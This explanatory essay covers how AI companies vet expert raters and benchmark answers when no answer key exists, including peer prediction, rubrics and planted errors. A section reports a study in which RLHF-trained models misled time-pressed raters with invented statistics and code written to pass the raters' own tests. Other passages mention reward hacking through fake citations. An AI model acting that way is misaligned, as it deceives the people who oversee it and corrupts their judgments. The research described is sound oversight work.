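Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a test maintained by the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so rechecking hundreds of them by hand takes a lot of specialists' time. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed them, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

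Models can also help in a simpler way, by showing a reviewer which answers to recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one of the models had answered correctly, and found two wrong answers in the key of a high-school exam. Most of the other flagged questions were just hard, or needed an image or an earlier question that the models hadn't seen.

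This saves the reviewer a lot of time, but like the physics audit, it misses errors where models agree with a wrong key. Reviewers who trust the models too much may also replace a correct but unusual answer with a common mistake. Klie and colleagues advise having people confirm any errors that software finds.

People can also overlook errors in their own datasets. *SALUS* (2026) checked a random 200 of the 1,534 development tasks in BIRD, a test in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. BIRD's makers had reviewed the tasks by hand for a November 2025 update and had changed 21 of those 68, but not the other 47.

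### When the auditor is the weaker judge

An audit measures how often annotators disagree with the auditor. How close that rate is to their error rate depends on how accurate the auditor is.

Suppose a physician answers yes/no questions about drugs and is right 95% of the time. Her auditor is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 14% of the questions, because she is right and he is wrong on 9.5% and the reverse on 4.5%. Her measured error rate is therefore 14%, nearly three times the real one. If the buyer replaces her answers with his whenever they differ, the share of wrong answers doubles from 5% to 10%.

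If the auditor shares the physician's mistakes, like the two clinicians in the asthma example, the audit will be too favourable.

An auditor doesn't need to be a better physician than the annotator. A less experienced doctor with an hour and a drug reference may judge a dose more reliably than a specialist who answered from memory in two minutes. Humanity's Last Exam made the mistake of giving reviewers only a few minutes to find errors in questions that contributors could spend as long as they liked on.

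Auditors can also lack the right expertise. Ansari and colleagues had Yale faculty and graduate researchers check problems in their own subfields. For CritPt, a test of research-level physics, they couldn't find suitable people for every subfield and audited only 56 of the 70 problems. They had no access to the official solutions, so their auditors worked out the answers themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol matched these answers 83% of the time before the auditors repaired any questions, although its published score on the full test was 32%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in grading, but without the official solutions, they couldn't check this explanation problem by problem.

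### How companies choose reviewers

Many projects have several layers of reviewers. If 20% of answers are wrong and each layer catches 60% of the errors it sees, one layer leaves 8% wrong and two leave 3.2%. The second layer will probably catch less than 60%, because the errors that got past the first reviewer are more convincing.

Expert-data vendors seem to publish little about how they choose reviewers. Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale AI helped build, is better documented. It chose reviewers mainly by their graduate degrees, so someone with a master's degree could have reviewed a professor's question.

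Another option, suggested by Klie and colleagues, is to give annotators who do well on gold items more demanding work, such as checking other people's answers. This at least relies on evidence of how well someone does the task, but gold items mostly cover clear-cut questions, and a reviewer's hardest decisions concern ambiguous ones. If a company instead promotes the annotators whose work its reviewers most often approve, it will tend to choose people who share those reviewers' mistakes.

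The buyer can also audit the reviewers by sending some of their decisions to a more senior expert, but eventually it runs out of more senior experts. The last reviewer can check a drug reference for the question about warfarin, but there may be nobody whose judgment on the question about the toddler's fever is clearly better than the first paediatrician's.

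## Judgments for which no answer key exists

Much of what AI companies now pay experts to judge resembles the question about the toddler's fever, whose answer nobody can look up.

### Why the key is missing

Sometimes qualified people disagree, as two paediatricians might about the fever. OpenAI has bought many answers to open-ended questions in other fields. The technology news site The Information quotes a question that asks for a comparison of ways to test how genetic variants affect gene activity, and for the best method on a budget of under $50,000. Two good geneticists could easily recommend different methods. At least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering such open-ended questions, which took about two hours each.

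In other cases the facts become known only after the rater has had to choose. For example, a 50-year-old writes that he has been tired and has lost a little weight. Answer A suggests waiting a month, and Answer B suggests blood tests this week. His doctors will probably know within a year what was wrong, but the rater has to choose this afternoon. Even if the company later learned the diagnosis, one case wouldn't show which advice is generally better for people like him.

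Checking can also cost more than the project can pay. Suppose a pair of medical answers contains 12 citations, and a physician needs ten minutes to find each paper and see whether it supports the claim. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, according to Dagens PS, so checking one pair would cost between $220 and $500. Checking 7,034 pairs, the number in *ClinAlign*, would cost at least $1.5 million. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls checking "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip". If nobody checks the citations, an answer that only looks well sourced earns the same reward as one that is well sourced.

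Some of a model's work is beyond any rater the company can find. A model might propose a treatment for a rare genetic disease that draws on cardiology, pharmacology and a dozen recent laboratory papers. A cardiologist could check the part about the heart, but perhaps nobody could check the whole plan. Mathematicians already have this problem. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* says it became clear around mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest mathematical problems, and very few people can follow a proof at that level.

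Finally, a question may be about values. An oncologist can say how long people with a particular advanced cancer usually live, but her training doesn't settle whether a chatbot should tell a patient who hasn't asked. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters' answers to such questions always express a preference. They cite sixty years of research in which people answered without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot based on how the question was worded. The inconsistency they found in RLHF data also skewed the ratings in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't correct the skew.

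The example of the toddler's fever has at least three of these problems. Paediatricians disagree about it, whether the child recovers is known only later, and how much to frighten a parent is partly a question of values.

### Gold items come from the easy end of the work

Gold items need answers that are certain, so they tend to be easy, and a rater's score on them may be a poor measure of how well the rater does the rest of the job.

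Suppose two raters each get 98% of clear items right, but on hard items one is right 85% of the time and the other 55%, barely better than a coin flip. Gold questions made from clear items won't distinguish them, even after a thousand questions. If a fifth of the work is hard, the better rater's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 85% = 95.4%, and the other's is 89.4%. Over 1,000 items, the better rater makes 46 mistakes and the other makes 106, with all 60 extra mistakes on hard items. A good model probably gets the clear items right already, so it has most to learn from the hard ones.

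Ten hard items with reliable answers would be far more useful. With a pass mark of eight, the better rater would pass 82% of the time and the weaker one 10%. But the buyer would need someone who can answer those items.

Gold scores help somewhat to predict how well a person will judge hard items, because someone who is careless with clear questions is probably careless with hard ones too. But once everyone left on the project scores 98%, the scores no longer help to tell those annotators apart. Similarly, in the German restaurant reviews, the expert's advantage showed clearly only on the hard version of the task.

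The example assumes the hard items have right answers, even if nobody on the project knows them. For the question about the cancer patient, it isn't clear what "right 85% of the time" would mean.

### When the model learns to persuade the rater

A rater's accuracy also depends on the model whose answers she is judging. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's work before and after RLHF. The researchers used tasks with an answer key so they could count the raters' mistakes, and they gave the raters little time.

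In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters were native English speakers recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,800 words), which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. Raters earned $3 if correct and $1.50 if not. The answer key came from people who had no time limit. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it.

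For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

RLHF barely increased the share of correct answers in any of the three versions, but raters approved more of them.

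| Version | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.)

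An error rate of 58.5% is worse than flipping a coin. Lack of effort doesn't explain it, since the raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Removing a few gullible raters wouldn't have fixed it either, because between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the version, made more mistakes after RLHF than before.

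The reading models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier model's inventions were sometimes nonsense. After RLHF, the model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and a rater wrote that the figures showed the answer was correct. Programs also became harder to follow after RLHF, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

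A screening result can therefore go out of date even if the rater hasn't changed. A buyer who had tested these people on the earlier model's mistakes would have overestimated how many of the later model's mistakes they would catch.

### Did ordinary training cause this?

Researchers dispute how often RLHF makes a model this persuasive. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults in the training code for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage. Under these conditions, training could still make the model's answers more convincing, but not more accurate.

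The three critics retrained a model with the Chatbot Arena reward. They restored the passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall with the newer model, so the cuts alone can't explain the original result.

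Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the part with human raters. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if shortened text explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that common training software also cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

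The reply's point about rushed raters is reasonable, but a company training a medical chatbot would presumably give it the whole question. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It weakens the finding about raters much less, because they had the full passage and still approved up to 70% of the wrong answers.

Other evidence suggests that answers can win approval without being accurate. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF. On one of the study's tests, vague wording, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common. Josh Dzieza's feature on data workers, excerpted by beSpacific, describes chatbots trained on people's grades as "very good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful".

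### Experts who struggle to write hard enough questions

In some fields, experts now struggle to write questions that are too hard for AI models. A buyer needs such questions if annotators are not to pass its gold items with a chatbot, so paying experts for harder items may not fix the selection effect in those fields.

In The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, a linguistics expert who helped train OpenAI's models said he could think of three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do. With GPT-5, in 2025, he managed one or two. He may also have used up his best ideas, so the drop may not be due only to the model's improvement.

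In an interview that Surge AI published in 2025, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for the company, presented an equation problem that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed to solve. After he explained the method, GPT-5 solved it, but the other two still failed. By 2026, according to Dagens PS, which draws on a Fast Company article, ChatGPT was taking half an hour over problems he had expected to last two years. Another mathematician, Bartosz Naskręcki, had spent about 20 years developing a problem for FrontierMath whose solution fills 13 dense pages. NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* reports that GPT-5.4 solved it in March 2026, in one of 11 attempts.

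People can still find weaknesses, because models fail in odd places. Dzieza's feature, in the Chinese version by 凤凰网, mentions models that can handle advanced physics questions but tell a traveller to change between two rail lines that never meet. Finding such failures takes time, imagination and sometimes a lot of preparation. For some projects, Mercor has teams of professionals invent a business, such as a mining company considering building data centres, and write a hundred or more documents about it. One worker recalled 16-hour days of this. Another team then uses the documents to set tasks that the model will fail.

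A gold question also needs a reliable answer. The harder the question, the fewer people can check its answer, and wrong answers got into Humanity's Last Exam when reviewers didn't have time to check them. Grechuk complained in 2025 that models gave him convincing wrong answers that took time to check. He thought mathematics could avoid this problem because a program can verify a formal proof.

### Hard questions that have gained a key

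Lean is a language in which people and models can write proofs that a program checks step by step. If the program accepts a proof, a company doesn't need a rater who understands it. Some very hard questions are therefore easier to grade than the one about the toddler's fever.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Its agents took 88 hours, according to Awan (2026) in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*. When no program can check a proof, the work falls to the few people who can do it. After an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, nine mathematicians verified the result, according to The Indian Express's *AI solved an 80-year maths problem*. Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* names four companies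 working on AI tools to verify proofs and says similar tools could later check computer code.

A person still has to judge whether the statement in Lean is the one the mathematician had in mind. For example, subtracting five from three gives zero in Lean if both are declared as natural numbers. Anyone who forgets this may write a valid proof of a slightly different claim.

Lean can't check whether a result is new either. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems, called this a "dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had only found solutions in the existing literature. A program could have checked all ten proofs without detecting that they were already published. Lean also can't determine who deserves the credit, which Awan discusses in the Navier–Stokes case, where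 the agents' work followed a lot of human research.

People also have to judge importance. IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) describes an 18-year-old student's website, which reports 2,616 solved problems, and notes that their significance is difficult to verify.

Bloom told The Indian Express that everyone who has read and understood a proof can agree on whether it is right, while people can argue about whether a piece of creative writing is any good. People can also argue about whether a proof is well written. If a company asks a mathematician to compare two proofs, it can use Lean to reject a wrong one. But if both are right and the company wants to know which would teach a student more, it has no answer key to check the mathematician's choice against.

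### Rubrics move the problem

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean. Dzieza points out that no objective test exists for financial analyses or advertising copy. AI companies have responded by paying professionals to write rubrics that serve as the test.

Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, does this sort of work for Mercor. She asks a model questions a patient might ask, such as whether a child with a fever should see a doctor, and steps in when an answer seems misleading, alarmist or not quite safe (Gold, 2026, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*). Mercor's experts grade answers with rubrics that they write after consulting others in their field.

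Suppose the medical project's rubric for the toddler's fever has three criteria. An answer gets six points for starting with the danger signs, four for reassuring the parent and three for explaining how to keep the child comfortable. The long answer meets the last two criteria and scores seven. The brief answer meets only the first and scores six, so the long answer wins. If the rubric's author had given the danger signs eight points, the brief answer would have won.

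The graders can apply either version perfectly, and the buyer can write gold items for them because it is fairly clear whether an answer starts with the danger signs. But the paediatricians' original disagreement remains in the choice between six points and eight, and gold items for the graders don't test the person who made that choice. Some companies pay other workers to grade the rubrics, but those workers also need a standard to grade against.

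Rubrics are still an improvement in some ways. Several paediatricians can spend a day arguing about one rubric that the company then uses on thousands of answers. The company could never afford that discussion for every answer. Critics can also see and object to a specific choice in a rubric, such as giving four points for reassurance, which they can't do with a bare preference label.

Applying a rubric isn't always mechanical, though. The HealthBench physicians were deciding whether an answer met a written criterion, and they disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. A rubric also rewards only what its author thought of, so a model can learn to satisfy every line and still frighten the parent in a way nobody listed. For poetry, the rubric's author first has to choose whose taste to write down. On Conversations with Tyler, Foody and his interviewer discussed whether models should learn the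 aesthetic standards of past eras instead of current ones, and having more poets grade verse can't settle that question.

### Agreement among people who are wrong

When a buyer has no answer key, agreement between raters is often the only figure it can calculate. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues that researchers who build educational AI rely on this figure too much. High agreement can hide superficial labels, cut discussion short and exclude other reasonable readings.

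Clearer guidelines might make this worse. If a buyer asks annotators to mark where a tutor encourages a student and gives them a list of phrases such as "well done", the annotators will agree almost perfectly, but they will all miss a tutor who encourages a student by asking a good question.

Thomas and colleagues rely more on argument than on measurement. They say one study found that high agreement masked poor judgments among annotators who shared biases or lacked expertise. That study's title is about people verifying labels made by language models, so the study may not have been designed to test this.

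Another study they describe shows how agreement can rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Two experts independently judged whether texts were factually consistent. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.486, and it rose to 0.851 after they discussed the items they disagreed on. The discussion probably corrected some mistakes, but two people who talk until they agree will score well even when the more confident one is wrong. Answers from a single language model, PaLM 2, to differently worded prompts scored 0.750, which measures how consistent the model was rather than how accurate.

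The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that raters can agree more often while their judgment gets worse. Raters approved 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with RLHF on the Chatbot Arena reward, and 70.2% afterwards. If every wrong answer was equally convincing and raters decided independently, two raters would have given the same verdict on a wrong answer about 50% of the time before training and 58% afterwards. A buyer without an answer key would have seen both approval and agreement rise.

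## Ways to check raters without known answers

Without an answer key, a buyer can compare a rater's judgments with the rater's own earlier ones, with other people's, or with facts that emerge later. The buyer can also alter the items so that it knows something about them. Psychologists and economists developed several of these methods for other purposes, so some of the evidence comes from golf, mental arithmetic and consumer surveys.

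### Does the rater give the same answer twice?

In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau proposed a way to measure skill in jobs without right answers, such as reviewing films or sentencing offenders. They argued that a good judge responds differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index divides the variation in a person's ratings of different cases by the variation in that person's repeated ratings of the same case.

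Suppose two raters in the medical project each score three chatbot answers from 1 to 10, and score them again a week later.

| Answer about | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| A rash | 2, then 3 | 4, then 7 |
| A cough | 5, then 5 | 6, then 3 |
| A burn | 9, then 8 | 5, then 8 |
| Variation between answers | 18.2 | 2.0 |
| Variation on repeats | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| CWS index | 54.5 | 0.44 |

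(Both kinds of variation are mean squares, the averages of squared differences that statisticians use in an analysis of variance.)

In a long test, someone who picks numbers at random scores about 1 on the index. Someone who gives every answer a 5 is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish between answers, so the index doesn't reward this. But a rater who scores purely by length gives a repeated answer the same score every time, so their index is infinite.

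*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) tested the CWS index on tasks with right answers to see how much it misses. Twenty students added and multiplied numbers that they saw for three to five seconds, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine places. The researchers ranked everyone by CWS and by accuracy, and the two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The golf result is quite impressive because the researchers calculated the index only from how far each ball travelled, without using the target's position. With so few people, both figures are rough, and the true correlation for arithmetic could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.75.

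Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average worked better on both tasks, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. That makes sense if most of the group is fairly good at the task. In the asthma example, this ranking would put C, the best clinician, last. CWS wouldn't penalise C for disagreeing with the others, but A and B would also score well if they made the same mistake every time.

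People often change their answers when they repeat a preference comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. That is the rate expected if each person had a usual favourite in every pair and picked it with 80% probability each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When participants had originally called an answer only slightly better, they repeated their choice 59% of the time. The researchers then tested models only on comparisons with strong preferences. A buyer who measured consistency on closely matched answers might reject people for changing their choice between two equally good ones.

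Inconsistency can also be a sign of learning. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated some images after six months, and the new ratings agreed only moderately with the old ones (weighted kappa 0.54). The researchers concluded from the differences that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people.

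Consistency also doesn't show which rater is right when two disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. When the same pairs came back in reverse order, the ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Annotators also gave planted pairs of identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. They were therefore consistent and attentive, but the correlation between different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning was only 0.45.

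### Paying raters to agree

The simplest way to check raters against each other is to pay a rater when her answer matches someone else's. The problem is that this can discourage her from using knowledge that other raters lack. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and illustrates this problem with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A rater who recognises the species is better off typing "lynx", because her partner probably won't know it is Iberian. In the medical project, a paediatrician would have the same reason to leave out anything that most raters would miss.

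*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a method called peer prediction to remove that reason. The buyer uses a rater's report to forecast what another rater will say, then pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast was.

Their worked example is about product reviews, but its numbers can also be applied to chatbot answers. Suppose half of the answers are sound, and raters find nothing wrong with 85% of the sound ones and 45% of the unsound ones. A rater who has found a fault can calculate that there is a 54% chance another rater will find nothing wrong with the same answer. If she is paid for agreement, she should therefore say that the answer was fine.

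Under peer prediction, if the rater reports the fault, the buyer forecasts a 54% chance that the other rater will report "nothing wrong" and a 46% chance of "fault". If she reports that nothing is wrong, the forecast becomes 71% and 29%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability the buyer gave to the other rater's actual report. Honesty earns her an average of 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69, while lying earns 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75. The buyer can add a constant so that nobody owes money, and can multiply all the scores to make careful reading worth the effort.

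The buyer has to know these probabilities in advance, and the raters have to believe them. Honesty is the best choice only if the other raters are honest too. If they all agree to report "nothing wrong" every time, each earns ln 0.71 = −0.34 per item, which is more than the average of about −0.63 when everyone tells the truth.

Real workers have found that kind of loophole. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which people on Mechanical Turk played a simple peer-prediction game for many rounds and could see what each combination of reports would pay. They soon began coordinating on false reports that paid more, while a comparison group paid a flat fee was more honest. The experiment favoured the flat fee, because the game made collusion unusually easy and telling the truth took no effort. Raters who never see the payment rule and are rarely paired with the same partner twice should find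 it harder to coordinate.

### When the raters share a chatbot

A later method, correlated agreement, removes the reward for always giving the same answer. A rater gains credit when her answer matches a peer's answer to the same question, and loses credit when it matches the peer's answer to a different question. Raters who report "nothing wrong" every time match equally often in both cases, so they score zero.

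Raters who copy the same chatbot still do well under this rule, because their answers match on each question and vary between questions. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) correct for this by having the buyer ask a chatbot the same questions, then apply the rule separately to each group of questions that got the same answer from the chatbot.

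Suppose the chatbot picks answer A in 100 comparisons. Two physicians each pick B in 30 of them, including 20 where both do. They agree on 80 of the 100 comparisons, but a random answer from one physician would match a random answer from the other 58% of the time, so their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the chatbot always picks A. She agrees with either physician 70% of the time, whether or not their answers are about the same comparison, so her score is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

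Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 preference comparisons. They replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often each method ranked a genuine rater above a cheat. The new method did so 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% to 70% for four older methods, including Dawid and Skene's at 68%. In the worst cases the older methods fell below 50%, which means they ranked cheats above genuine raters more often than the reverse. On a dataset of hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the new method beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points.

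The method depends on the buyer guessing which chatbot the cheats use, or choosing a similar one. Someone could still beat it by doing the work and then blending her own answers with a chatbot's, though few people would put in that extra work to cheat. An honest physician who agreed with the chatbot about everything would also score zero. A low score is therefore a reason to look at someone's work more closely, but weak grounds for dismissal on its own.

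### Peer prediction between language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to check language models instead of people. A small model predicts the wording of one participant's answer, first without and then with another participant's answer. The second participant is scored by how much its answer raises the log-probability of the prediction, because an honest, informative answer should help more than a misleading one.

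Qiu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it, without an answer key, to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the model that did the predicting had only 135 million parameters. Oddly, the method worked better with a weak predictor than a strong one. The researchers suggest that a strong predictor can mostly work out the answer by itself, so it gains less from an honest participant and loses less to a dishonest one.

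The correlation between the scores and accuracy varied widely by subject, from 0.80 for mathematics and 0.75 for physics to 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. If human raters show the same pattern, peer prediction will work best in subjects where buyers can often get an answer key anyway.

Groups of dishonest participants were a problem here too. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results became mixed only when three were.

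### The Bayesian truth serum

Buyers rarely know the probabilities that peer prediction needs. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids the need for them by asking each person to give an answer and to predict how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

The score is ln(x/y), where x is the share of people who gave the answer and y is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted. Suppose the buyer shows a large group of physicians the two answers about the toddler's fever. On average they predict that 25% will prefer B, the brief one, but 40% do. Everyone who chose B scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and everyone who chose A scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

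The full method also scores each person's predictions. For each answer, it multiplies the actual share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted share to the actual share, then adds the results. A physician who predicted the actual shares, 60% for A and 40% for B, gets zero, the highest possible score. One who predicted 75% and 25% gets 0.60 × ln(0.75/0.60) + 0.40 × ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.05.

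*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains why this should make people honest, using a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have exaggerated tend to think it is more common than people who haven't, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts on average. People who have never exaggerated expect the same of "no". Each person should therefore expect their honest answer to score best, even if they think most people disagree with them.

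The physicians can't all be right about which answer is better for the toddler. But those who preferred A may have been just as honest as those who preferred B, so a buyer shouldn't reject them for a low score on one question. The score also doesn't show which answer is better.

Collusion and shared mistakes can produce the same figures. Suppose 25% of physicians honestly prefer B and everyone predicts this correctly. In a group of 100, 20 people secretly agree to choose B whatever they think. The other 80 vote honestly, which adds 20 votes for B. B's share is 40%, and the colluders earn 0.47 each for their answers. The figures are the same if the 20 never met but all copied a chatbot that prefers B.

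The original method also needs many people. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models, works with groups of 64 responses and still has to deal with each response's small effect on its own score. In a panel of five physicians, each person's vote would be a fifth of the share that determines her pay. Other researchers have designed versions for two or three people, but these are more complicated.

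### Does the truth serum work, or just the announcement?

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by showing people names and terms, a third of them fake, and asking which they recognised. In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. The researchers told some of them that a scoring system invented by an MIT professor rewarded honesty, and that the top third would earn $25 each. They asked the others to be honest and gave them a one-in-three chance of winning $25. The truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer of the fake items but about as many of the real ones, and took almost a minute longer over the survey. The effect was larger when the researchers gave everyone a reason to lie by offering ten cents for each item they said they recognised.

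Lehmann doubts that most studies of this kind test the formula. The researchers tell participants that honesty will maximise their pay but don't explain how. He calls this the "intimidation method" and finds good evidence that it makes people more honest. But a buyer could make the same announcement and then pay at random. The announcement may also be false, since honesty pays best only if the method's assumptions hold and other people are honest too.

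Weaver and Prelec's third experiment is better evidence for the formula. Nobody told the participants that honesty would be rewarded, but they saw their scores during the survey and claimed to recognise fewer fake items as it went on. Lehmann still considers the evidence too weak to recommend these methods for practical use, and thinks simpler methods might work better because people would understand them.

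### Planting a flaw

A buyer who can't tell whether an answer is good can still test raters by adding an error to it. For example, nobody on the project may be able to judge a whole treatment plan for a rare genetic disease, but if the buyer multiplies one of the doses by ten, a good rater should object to that dose. Programmatic gold worked this way with shop listings, but here the buyer knows the right verdict only on the altered detail, not on the whole answer.

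For OpenAI's 2024 study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that a model had written, then described each bug as if they had found it during a review. The researchers used these known bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. They also tested it on code with mistakes that models had made on their own, where people preferred critiques by models to those by human contractors 63% of the time. A company could use the inserted bugs to test human reviewers.

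A test that plants errors in answers would also have to count false alarms, because a rater who objects to every answer will catch every planted error. Suppose one rater objects to 90% of the altered answers and 60% of the unaltered ones, while another objects to 70% and 10%. The second rater is probably more useful, but some objections to unaltered answers may be correct, since those answers can have flaws the buyer doesn't know about.

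Planted errors can also help a buyer estimate how many real errors a rater has missed. If she finds 30 of 50 planted errors and 12 real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 20 real errors and she missed about eight. But people tend to plant clear errors, so she may find a smaller share of the real ones. If she finds only 30% of them, there were about 40 and she missed about 28.

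The test covers only the kind of flaw the buyer planted. A rater who is good at spotting altered doses may not notice that an answer never mentions going to hospital. In the toddler's fever example, the buyer could delete the danger signs from the brief answer and check that raters like it less. That would show that raters read the answer and care about danger signs, but choosing between the original brief answer and the reassuring one would be as hard as before.

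### Borrowing the key from better-qualified people

Some questions are too hard for the raters but not for experts. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed using such questions to test ways of supervising AI, an approach she called "sandwiching". The model's ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of experts. The supervisors get help, such as a chatbot, and researchers compare their answers with the experts' to see how well they did.

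In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), participants answered exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts that they didn't have time to read properly. They could discuss the questions with an unreliable chatbot. They did better with the chatbot than without it, and better than the chatbot did alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes.

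In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a text that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. The experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that a model's arguments don't always help. It may matter that the debate judges heard both sides.

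The medical project could have general practitioners judge answers about heart disease with a chatbot's help, then score their judgments against those of cardiologists. If they did well, the buyer might let them judge other heart questions that no cardiologist had seen. This would save money, but it assumes that the new questions are like the old ones and that the chatbot is no more misleading on them.

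The buyer also has to trust the cardiologists who supply the answer key, and they may disagree or share a mistake. If no cardiologist can judge a treatment plan, nobody can supply an answer key for it.

### Waiting for the outcome

A company can ask raters questions that will be answered later, such as whether a scientific finding will replicate or what a patient's tests will show, and score their answers when the results arrive.

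If raters answer with probabilities, the buyer can use the Brier score, which penalizes a rater by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scientist who thinks a finding has an 80% chance of replicating, and reports 80%, expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she reports 95% to sound confident, she expects 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.18. Honesty is her best choice whatever the other raters do, which isn't true under peer prediction or the truth serum.

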